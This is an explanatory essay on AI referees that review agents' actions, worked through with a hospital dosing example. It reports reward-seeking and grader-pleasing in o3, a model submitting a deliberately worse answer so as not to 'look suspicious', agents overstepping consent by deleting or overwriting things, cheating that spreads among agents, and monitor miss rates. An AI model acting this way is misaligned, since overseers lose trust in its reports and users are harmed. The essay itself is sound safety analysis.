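Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general with computation comparable to Alice's, and that an honest Alice can still win if two assumptions hold. First, she can answer every smaller claim that comes up. Second, the argument is "stable", meaning that small doubts about many claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller answer has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a *ρε* chance of changing, for some modest number *ρ*.

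A conclusion based on a majority of studies can meet this condition. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives *ρ* = 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right has *ρ* = 100, because a 1% doubt about each step could make the conclusion certain to fail. An argument for a drug dose is more like the chain, because the patient's kidney result, allergies and other drugs must all permit the dose, but it usually has far fewer steps.

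If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. The hospital would get more false alarms, but instability alone wouldn't let a harmful dose through. That protection still depends on accurate human judgement at the last step and on training that brings the agents close to their best strategies.

The guarantee may also be too weak to use in practice. An honest Alice's guaranteed average reward is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) for an argument *d* levels deep. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, which noise in training could easily hide. The bound on Bob's work also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims at each step. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so real arguments would need to have only a few claims at each step.

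The original version of the theorem, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who joined later found and fixed the error in the version dated July 2026. The corrected theorem answers the prime-number trick well in theory, but it doesn't show that language models would learn to play this way, or that a dispute over a patient's treatment can be broken down so neatly.

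### When there is no answer key

Khan, Kenton and their colleagues had an answer key, so they could mark every verdict as right or wrong. Some decisions have no answer key, and human judgement then has to serve as one, according to Anthropic's summary of *TASTE*. Baig and colleagues therefore looked for cases on which experts agreed.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

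The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The estimate for human experts was 77%, based on how often other researchers' scores implied the same choice. The other models scored about 41% or higher, and none was clearly better than guessing. On a test this small, guessing could score anywhere from about 40% to 60%, so the exact ranking means little.

Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. It did almost as well when it scored each proposal separately (58%), so the comparison format wasn't limiting its performance.

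The human figure of 77% should also be read with caution, because it describes experts on the clearest cases. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, and it rose further for pairs with a large gap in scores. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but more came from different views of what would work or what mattered. A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 did little written reasoning and couldn't search the web.

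A hospital would have the same problem with some of its decisions. It can test a referee on kidney doses against known limits, but its own doctors may disagree about whether a frail patient should have a harsh treatment at all. Before the hospital scores the referee against its doctors' decisions, it should find out how often the doctors agree with one another.

### What happens when models train against a referee?

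A developer can use a referee's verdicts as a reward to train the working agent to produce outputs the referee approves. This makes the agent better at the task only to the extent that the referee's approval matches the quality of the outputs.

Khan and colleagues found, on a small scale, that selecting for persuasive arguments can make judges either more or less accurate. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. With two debaters, this made judges more accurate, because persuasion helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. With a single consultant, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. An opponent may therefore make it safer to reward persuasion, but Khan and colleagues only selected arguments and didn't train the debaters on the judge's verdicts.

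Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied models that OpenAI had trained with rewards at scale in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. An agent that aims to do the task well and one that aims to please its grader behave alike whenever the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, the researchers took versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task, even at the expense of honesty. They trained the other on invented documents in which the grader rewarded honesty but OpenAI's leadership preferred finished tasks.

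Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. The models also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers on trivial matters of coding style. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

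Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

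The problem may persist in current products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, had the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. That is one commentator's view of one model, but it fits the trend in the o3 experiment.

The danger for the hospital is that the assistant learns what its referee does and doesn't check. If the referee checks only the standard dosing table, an assistant trained on its verdicts gets no reward for checking the kidney result, and the referee will approve the harmful antibiotic order every time. More training against the same referee would make this worse. The hospital should keep one referee, and a set of cases marked by pharmacists, out of training. If the training referee approves more orders but the assistant does no better on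 the pharmacists' cases, the assistant is probably just learning what that referee will approve.

Even this check can fail. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised an apparent conflict between grader and user as a test, and sided with the user because they expected the evaluators to reward that. An assistant that recognises the pharmacists' cases as tests could likewise prescribe more carefully on them than on the ward, so the cases should look as much like ordinary orders as possible.

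## What safety policy does a reviewer follow?

A referee needs rules as well as information. The assistant's instructions are a poor substitute because they are about getting the hospital's patients treated, and a blocked order gets in the way of that. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI optimises Codex to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. Codex's reviewer has the narrower job of deciding whether a proposed action may run.

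The hospital's referee likewise only decides whether this order may go ahead, and doesn't have to cure the infection or choose a better antibiotic. Keeping the rules for that decision separate makes them easier to test, because the hospital can try a new rule on old orders without changing the assistant. But a referee that only had to prevent harm could block every order, so the rules also have to cover what it should let through.

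### The parts of a policy

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the default policies for their coding agents' referees. Auto mode for Claude Code, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, shows the main parts:

| Part | What it settles | Default in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted boundary | Which places count as inside | The project's folder and the code repository linked to it |
| Block rules | What the referee refuses unless something overrides the rule | For example, mass deletion of cloud storage |
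| Exceptions | Which harmless actions a block rule would otherwise catch | For example, installing software that the project already lists |
| Consent | When a user's request lifts a block | The user has described the exact action |
| Absolute prohibitions | What no request can lift | Sending private data or secrets outside |
| After a refusal | What the agent may do next | Look for a safer way, and after repeated refusals wait for a person |

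The referee applies the rules in a fixed order, set out in Anthropic's configuration guide. Absolute prohibitions come first, and neither an exception nor a request from the user can lift them. Ordinary block rules come next, and either an exception or a specific request can lift one. Absolute prohibitions were not among the parts that users could customise in March, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists them among the recent additions. A user who still wants to take an absolutely prohibited action has to leave auto mode or do it by hand.

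The trusted boundary matters most in practice, and it is the only part of the policy that most organisations need to fill in. A referee can't reliably apply a rule against sending data "outside" until the policy specifies which servers belong to the company. OpenAI draws a similar boundary for its internal use of Codex, which can reach expected internet destinations, can't reach unwanted ones and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. In the hospital, the boundary would also have to specify which records the referee should trust.

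Developers change block rules as they learn where the rules fail. In March, the default rules stopped Claude Code from adding code directly to a project's main version. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, later versions allow this but check the code itself for things like passwords. The newer rule blocks less routine work and targets the harm more directly.

A program can enforce some rules without a model. Claude Code lets an organisation write fixed rules that a program applies before the referee sees the action, and Anthropic recommends these for anything that must never run. The hospital could do the same with its maximum doses, if pharmacists first work out which rules a program can check.

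### Three tiers and two looks

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers so that the referee doesn't have to review every action. The first tier covers tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions that the user has already allowed through narrow rules. The second covers edits inside the project's folder. These run without review, although in later versions the referee checks changes to a few sensitive files. The third tier is everything else, including most commands and web requests.

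The referee first checks third-tier actions with the fast filter, which answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the referee reviews the same material again with a different final instruction, and reasons through the case before ruling.

At both stages of review, auto mode shows the referee only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. In Anthropic's tests, the referee missed more actions that overstepped the user's request when it could also read the explanations and results. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Leaving out tool results also protects the referee from instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file.

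The drawback is that the referee can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job using a number the user never mentioned, the agent may have looked the number up or made it up.

A hospital couldn't accept that drawback, because whether a dose is safe depends on the test results. It should hide the assistant's arguments from the referee but let the referee read the kidney result directly from the laboratory system. Claude Code has moved a little in this direction. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software itself now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the referee.

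### What the second look costs

The second look can release an action the first look flagged, but it can't block one the first look passed, so it can remove false alarms and add misses but not the reverse. In Anthropic's tests, it cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%.

The second look released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, and about 11% of the dangerous ones. It did better on 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside, where it released only about 4% of what the first look had caught, raising misses from 1.8% to 5.7%.

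The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses among 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes actions that nobody noticed. Those may be harder for a referee to notice too.

For dangerous drugs, the hospital might not want to release an order on the second look alone. With these error rates, the two looks would disagree on about 80 of its 1,000 orders, two of them harmful, and a pharmacist could read those 80.

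### Why do most misses concern consent?

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the referee recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent tried to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. The referee found something that looked like approval and didn't check whether it covered the damage the action could do.

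A reviewer can usually tell whether an action is dangerous more easily than whether the user consented to it. A command to delete files is dangerous whoever asked for it, but consent depends on a conversation in which people leave a lot unsaid. An agent that oversteps is often trying to help, so its action is nearly always related to the request. In an example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computer cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

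The policy already treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a general request doesn't authorise a specific destructive step. Anthropic tried to reduce the misses further by rewording the referee's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

The hospital faces the same difficulty if it lets the referee infer consent from messages. A doctor who writes "treat the infection" has not asked for seven days at the full dose. The hospital can leave less to interpret by asking the doctor to approve a particular drug, dose and duration, which a program could compare with the order. The doctor, not the assistant, has to fill in the approval.

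A user's consent can also get lost when one agent gives work to another. The second agent receives the first one's instruction where a user's request would appear, so the task looks fully authorised. Claude Code's referee therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, each action the second agent takes, and that agent's whole history before the results go back. In the hospital, a pharmacy agent that releases drugs shouldn't treat the assistant's request as a doctor's approval.

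Users can state limits as well as permissions. If a user tells Claude Code to wait for a review before it releases new software, the referee blocks the release until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. But these limits exist only in the conversation and can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long one, so Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule. A patient's refusal of a drug should likewise go in the medical record, where every later check will find it.

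### What happens after a refusal?

When the referee blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually has to make one more attempt. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. An approved action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total.

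Three refusals in a row are unlikely to be bad luck. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent checks would all be false alarms about once in 16 million times. A long session could reach 20 false alarms by chance, but only after around 5,000 ordinary actions. More often, repeated refusals have a common cause. The agent may be pursuing something it shouldn't, or the referee may lack a fact about the company's systems, which Anthropic says is the usual explanation. A person needs to investigate in either case.

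The limits don't catch actions that the referee wrongly approves. Suppose an agent proposes three dangerous actions, and the referee has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. The referee will approve at least one of them 43% of the time, and in those cases the agent won't reach three refusals in a row. A hospital that used the same limits for drug orders would wait too long to involve a pharmacist, and should do so after one or two refusals.

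The reviewer also needs a plan for when nobody is watching. In March, Claude Code would end any unattended session that reached either limit. It now leaves the blocked action undone and lets the agent carry on. That may suit a programmer who checks the results in the morning, but a patient with a serious infection can't wait until then for an antibiotic. In a hospital, the delay caused by a refusal can itself do harm, so the reviewer should alert someone who can act on the refusal.

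### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit the project and run commands without asking. It needs approval to do anything outside. Since April 2026, users have been able to hand those approvals to Auto-review, a separate agent with its own policy. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this works with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex took 9,280 inside the sandbox, and Auto-review reviewed the other 720. It approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

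OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the main things the policy blocks: sending private data to untrusted places, searching for passwords and similar credentials, weakening security, and causing destruction that is hard to undo. The policy also rates each action's risk. According to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the rules allow them, high-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and the referee always refuses critical-risk actions.

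Auto-review gets more information than Anthropic's referee. It reads the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. The extra information should make it better at telling where a detail came from, but it also gives the agent's account of events more influence. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same actions, so it isn't clear which is better.

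Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had also approved. The remaining 0.9% look like false alarms, but some users may have approved actions that deserved a refusal, so the figure measures agreement with users rather than accuracy. Auto-review denied 90.3% of invented cases of overstepping and 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions to steal secrets, upload data or run hostile code. The second figure falls to 90.2% when deletion and data tampering are included, mostly because the reviewer judged some of those cases not serious enough to block.

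Auto-review's 90.3% doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's referee, which caught 83%, because OpenAI invented its cases, while Anthropic's came from real sessions. This difference can matter a lot. Anthropic's referee missed 17% of the real cases but only 5.7% of the invented ones.

OpenAI's Codex stops its current turn after Auto-review refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed, so occasional false alarms don't add up over a long session. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for that exact action and for one retry. Auto-review still checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal. A hospital could copy the one-retry limit to keep a single approval from becoming a standing permission.

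Trębacz and colleagues don't present Auto-review as a guarantee. Testers found that it sometimes wrongly approved commands. It reviews only actions that need approval to leave the sandbox, and it isn't meant to protect against a model that hides its aims. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines Auto-review with other safeguards, including the sandbox and monitoring.

Both systems have changed since these tests. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans in August, after a study in which the mode blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 human testers did. Apollo Research, a British safety company, had also attacked auto mode with invented cases. The referee's miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review at around the same time and revised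 one of its checks in October.

Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products in July on the same 72 scenarios with planted instructions. None of the attacks on Claude models in auto mode succeeded, whereas 5.83% succeeded against a GPT-5.6 model with Auto-review. But with no referee, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for the GPT model. Most of the difference therefore came from the working agents, and the test can't show which referee is better. The test also predates OpenAI's new version.

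The working agent must not be able to alter its reviewer, however good the reviewer's policy is, as a security researcher argues in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

### Policies that a model reads

Many older safety filters learn a fixed set of categories from labelled examples. To change a rule, the developer has to collect new labels and retrain the filter. Some newer classifiers read a written policy each time they are used. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The user supplies the policy and the material to check, and the model reasons about whether the material breaks the policy. With a classifier like this, the hospital could change a dosing rule by editing a sentence in the policy.

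The referees in Claude Code and Codex also take rules in ordinary language. Anthropic suggests users describe their systems as they would to a new engineer. A company using Codex can replace the part of the policy about its own organisation, and individual users can write their own policy if the company hasn't set one.

It is easy to make mistakes when writing these rules. In Claude Code, an organisation that supplies its own list of block rules loses all the default ones unless its list includes them. Both companies advise users to start from a copy of the defaults. Rules from different levels can also conflict. An exception that one programmer adds can override an ordinary block set by the whole organisation, so the organisation should put anything it won't compromise on among the absolute prohibitions or the fixed rules. The hospital would need to do the same, or an exception that suits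 one ward could weaken a rule meant for every ward.

Claude Code has a command that asks a model to look for custom rules that are ambiguous, redundant or likely to cause false alarms. This can catch bad wording, but it can't show how the referee will apply a rule, so the hospital should rerun the referee on a set of past orders marked by pharmacists after every change to the wording of the rules.

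### Who is responsible for the whole result?

If several agents share the work, each may leave safety to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and even treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445.

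Faced with this conflict, teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models and no more than five for the other two models. Team members were less likely to test the finished software on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did. These three differences statistically account for 84% of the gap, but the researchers only observed the behaviour, so they can't be sure it was the cause.

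Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Nor did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. Two other changes were more promising. In one, the manager made a single programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. Across the five models, these were the average gains in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

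| Arrangement | Sepsis software | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (inconclusive) | +4.3 |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (inconclusive) |
| Specification and lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent, no team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

A second task was a news recommender, where safety meant showing less misinformation. The safety lead alone made little difference there, and only combining the lead with the specification helped fairly consistently on both tasks. The two seem to work differently. A lead made it more likely that someone would test the software and fix it. The specification hardly affected this, but apparently made the agents more cautious in general.

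A higher safety score here doesn't mean better medical judgement, because software that treated every patient would catch every case. The experiments also used only Claude models, and the agents were building software, not reviewing orders. Still, the hospital could easily have the same problem. If one agent chooses the drug, another sets the dose and a third checks for interactions, each may rely on another to read the kidney result. The hospital should make one reviewer responsible for the whole order, let that reviewer block it, and give every agent the same written safety requirements.

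### Bad work can spread after a refusal

A reviewer's refusal stops the action, but other agents may still see the refused work and copy it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work.

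Vaid then had an AI reviewer judge the cheats, and it approved only one of 172. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that later saw the cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", still cheated. The rejected code showed them a way to pass the test, which no honest solution did. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected work from the shared record would prevent this, but doing so would be an easy precaution for the hospital.

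Approving bad work is harder to undo. After an honest agent warned the team about a cheat, 20% of agents went on to cheat if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had marked it as accepted. A later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%. If the hospital's referee approves a harmful order, the hospital should therefore correct the order and also remove it from anything that other agents use as an example.

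How developers describe approval to the working agent may also affect whether it cheats. Vaid told some agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among 68 agents that had an empty team record and weren't told this, four cheated. It would be safer to tell the hospital's assistant what makes an order safe than what the referee accepts.

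These results come from a narrow setting. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But hospitals also have requirements that an honest agent can't meet. If an order form requires a recent kidney result and nobody has done the test, the assistant needs a way to report this, or it may enter a false result that the form accepts.

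### A policy for the medication referee

A short policy for the hospital's referee could read as follows:

1. Take test results, allergies, weight and current drugs directly from the patient's record, and dose limits from the pharmacy's approved list. Treat the assistant's summary as unverified.
2. Always block an order that is for the wrong patient, exceeds the pharmacy's absolute maximum dose or contains a drug that has caused this patient a life-threatening reaction. No approval lifts this block. Staff who still want to give the drug must order it by hand.
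3. Block an order if the dose, frequency or duration is outside the limits for the patient's latest kidney result, weight or age, or if the pharmacy lists the combination of drugs as dangerous.
4. As an exception to rule 3, allow a full first dose despite poor kidney function if the pharmacy's list permits it and the order reduces the later doses.
5. Lift a block under rule 3 only if an authorised prescriber has seen the objection and approved this drug, dose and duration for this patient. General instructions, approvals of earlier orders and messages from other agents don't count.
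6. Escalate to the pharmacist if a necessary result is missing, out of date or contradicted by another, or if none of the rules fits the case.
7. After a refusal, send the assistant the rule and the evidence, and accept one revised order or a report that it can't write a safe one. If the revised order also fails, or if a delay could harm the patient, alert the pharmacist immediately.
8. Keep refused orders out of the examples and notes that other agents read.

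Under this policy, the seven-day antibiotic order passes rule 2 because the standard dose is below the absolute maximum, but rule 3 blocks it because of the kidney result. The exception in rule 4 doesn't apply, since the order leaves the later doses unchanged, and no prescriber has approved it after seeing the objection. The referee refuses the order and cites the kidney test. If the assistant then keeps the first dose and reduces the others to within the pharmacy's limits, the new order passes.

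A program could apply rule 2 and most of rule 3, as long as the record and the pharmacy's list are machine-readable. The model would mainly handle rule 6, which requires detecting that a case doesn't fit. Rule 6 is also the most likely to fail without warning, because a referee that misses an unusual case will approve the order.

The policy covers only what is on the pharmacy's list, so the hospital should put a named pharmacist in charge of it, who should also review the orders the referee blocked and a sample of those it approved. Pharmacists would also have to decide how old a kidney result can be and set the confidence threshold for the referee to approve an order without human review.

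## At what confidence should a reviewer approve, block or escalate?

The medication policy doesn't specify how unlikely harm must be before the referee may approve an order without a pharmacist. That threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Given the probability *p* that an order would harm the patient, the referee should take the action with the lowest expected loss.

### Thresholds from costs

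Suppose that approving a harmful order costs 1,000, blocking a safe one costs 20, and a pharmacist's check costs 5. Only the ratios matter, so the unit could be pounds or minutes of work. If the pharmacist never makes a mistake, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Approve | 1,000*p* |
| Block | 20(1 − *p*) |
| Escalate | 5 |

The referee should approve an order when *p* is below 0.5%, because approving then costs less than escalating (1,000*p* < 5). It should block when *p* is above 75%, because blocking then costs less than escalating (20(1 − *p*) < 5), and escalate when *p* is in between. If a miss costs *M*, a wrongful block *B* and a check *C*, the two limits are *C*/*M* and 1 − *C*/*B*.

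*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the lower limit from the working agent's perspective. An agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − *C*/*M*, which is 99.5% with the hospital's costs.

An order that the hospital's imaginary reviewer flags carries a risk of about 25%, and an unflagged one about 0.4%, so the hospital should escalate the flagged orders and approve the others:

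| Policy | Cost per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|
| Approve everything | 20,000 |
| Escalate everything | 5,000 |
| Approve unflagged orders, block flagged ones | 4,980 |
| Approve unflagged orders, escalate flagged ones | 4,325 |

The four missed orders account for 4,000 of the 4,325. Approving unflagged orders is only narrowly justified, because their risk is just under the limit. If a miss cost 1,200 instead of 1,000, the limit would fall to 0.42%, and the pharmacist would have to check every order.

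### When the pharmacist misses things too

Now suppose that the pharmacist catches only 13.6% of harmful orders, the rate measured in a test of human reviewers. Escalating then costs 5 for the check plus 864*p* for the harm that gets through. That is less than the cost of approving only if *p* is above 3.7%, and less than the cost of blocking only if *p* is below 1.7%. No order meets both conditions, so escalating never has the lowest cost. The referee should approve when *p* is below about 2% and block when it is above. At that threshold, the cost of approving, 1,000*p*, equals the cost of blocking, 20(1 − *p*).

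With these costs, escalation is not worthwhile at any level of risk unless the pharmacist catches more than about a quarter of harmful orders. Even a fairly good pharmacist misses enough of them to greatly narrow the range of risk at which escalation is worthwhile. If the pharmacist catches 80%, that range is 0.6% to 6.8%. Escalating an order with a 25% risk to that pharmacist would cost 55, compared with 15 for blocking it.

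Blocking looks attractive here because a wrongful block has a cost of only 20. That figure might suit a vitamin supplement, but delaying an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis could be nearly as harmful as giving the wrong dose. The hospital should therefore set different costs and thresholds for different drugs.

The model also treats every miss as equally harmful, although kidney failure is worse than a rash. It treats a correct block as harmless, although the patient still needs treatment, and it assumes that the pharmacist never rejects a safe order.

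It also assumes that the hundredth check of the day costs the same and is as reliable as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of checks, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further check, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 checks and 125 mostly difficult actions by coding agents, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the system escalated everything, compared with 22% when it escalated 72% of the actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan didn't measure any real reviewers. But if people do tire like this, unnecessary escalations make them less reliable on the necessary ones.

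Nobody knows exactly how much worse one kind of error is than the other, so the hospital should try several weightings. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this for donated kidneys, where a model helps decide whether to offer an organ in the usual order or out of sequence. The paper gives one kind of error a weight of 1 and the other a weight of *β*, which puts the threshold at 1/(1 + *β*). It reports results for seven values of *β*, from 0.1 to 9, which move the threshold from 91% to 10%. If the hospital would prefer the same policy across the plausible range of weights, it doesn't need to settle on exact ones.

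### What makes a probability usable?

The thresholds work only if *p* is accurate. A referee is well calibrated if about 10% of the orders it rates at 10% risk are harmful, and likewise at other risk levels. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimates raises the expected cost, because it shifts the threshold the system applies. If the referee underestimates every risk by one percentage point, it will approve orders with a true risk of up to 1.5%, three times the limit.

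A referee that gives every order a 2% risk is perfectly calibrated in this hospital but useless, because its scores don't separate wrong orders from right ones. Researchers usually measure that separation with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Most calibration tests are also far too coarse to check a limit of 0.5%. They typically use questions that models often get wrong, and sort the answers into ten or 15 bands of confidence. A model can do well on such a test even if it is right only 97% of the time when it says it is 99.5% sure.

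### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model for one. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues had 15 models answer 200 four-option questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. They scored the replies with the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing strategy. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among the newer models tested. A Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a good one doesn't prove good calibration by itself.

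A model may also fail to act on its confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate their predictions were likely to be on decisions such as loan approvals, then let them choose between acting and escalating. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% to more than 100%. A value above 100% is possible because it comes from a fitted line, and it means the model would usually escalate even if it were certain to be right. The values for two GPT-5 models of different sizes differed by 38 percentage points. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figures, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

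Telling models how much worse a wrong answer is than an escalation helped some more than others. When told that a wrong answer was four times as bad, a small Qwen model made the better choice by that measure 63.9% of the time, up from 62.0%. With extended reasoning as well, it did so 78.8% of the time. The hospital could avoid the problem by having the model report only a score and using a program to compare it with the threshold.

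### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Some systems let programs read these probabilities, so the hospital could see how much the referee assigned to "approve" and to "block".

Training a model to follow instructions or reason better tends to make its confidence scores less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 6 percentage points to about 22 when the trained models were used in their normal chat format. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, now a common way to improve reasoning, made overconfidence worse. In *Semantic Calibration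 Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), many instruction-trained models put nearly all their probability on one option for almost every question, and a threshold can't separate good answers from bad ones if they all have the same score.

Part of a model's overconfidence comes from rating an answer presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that confidence, measured by token probabilities, was 16 points higher on average when an answer was presented as the model's own than when the same answer came from the user. The difference was 27 points when the model chose from phrases such as "very high". Presenting the answer as the user's avoids this increase. A separate referee already receives the assistant's order this way, but to measure the referee's confidence in its own verdict, the hospital should ask in a new conversation and present the verdict as someone else's.

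The assistant's token probabilities may be more informative than the referee's. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, paired an agent that wrote an assessment with an auditor that checked it. Token probabilities detected serious reasoning failures by the writer with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.634 for failures by the auditor. This result comes only from scoring work against a rubric, so the hospital would have to test whether it holds for drug orders.

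### Agreement across runs

Another approach is to ask the same model many times and use the share of matching answers as its confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question. On graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The medium-sized model gave matching answers less often but was wrong in only 36% of its high-agreement cases.

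A smaller check on Claude models had a similar result. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20%. Some of the questions may have faulty answer keys, and all of them are much harder than a routine drug order. Still, the results show that a figure such as "80% agreement" doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right.

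Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the largest GPT-4.1 model kept the same majority answer in every order on only 56% of questions. The hospital would therefore get a stricter test by rewording the question or reordering its options between runs than by repeating it unchanged.

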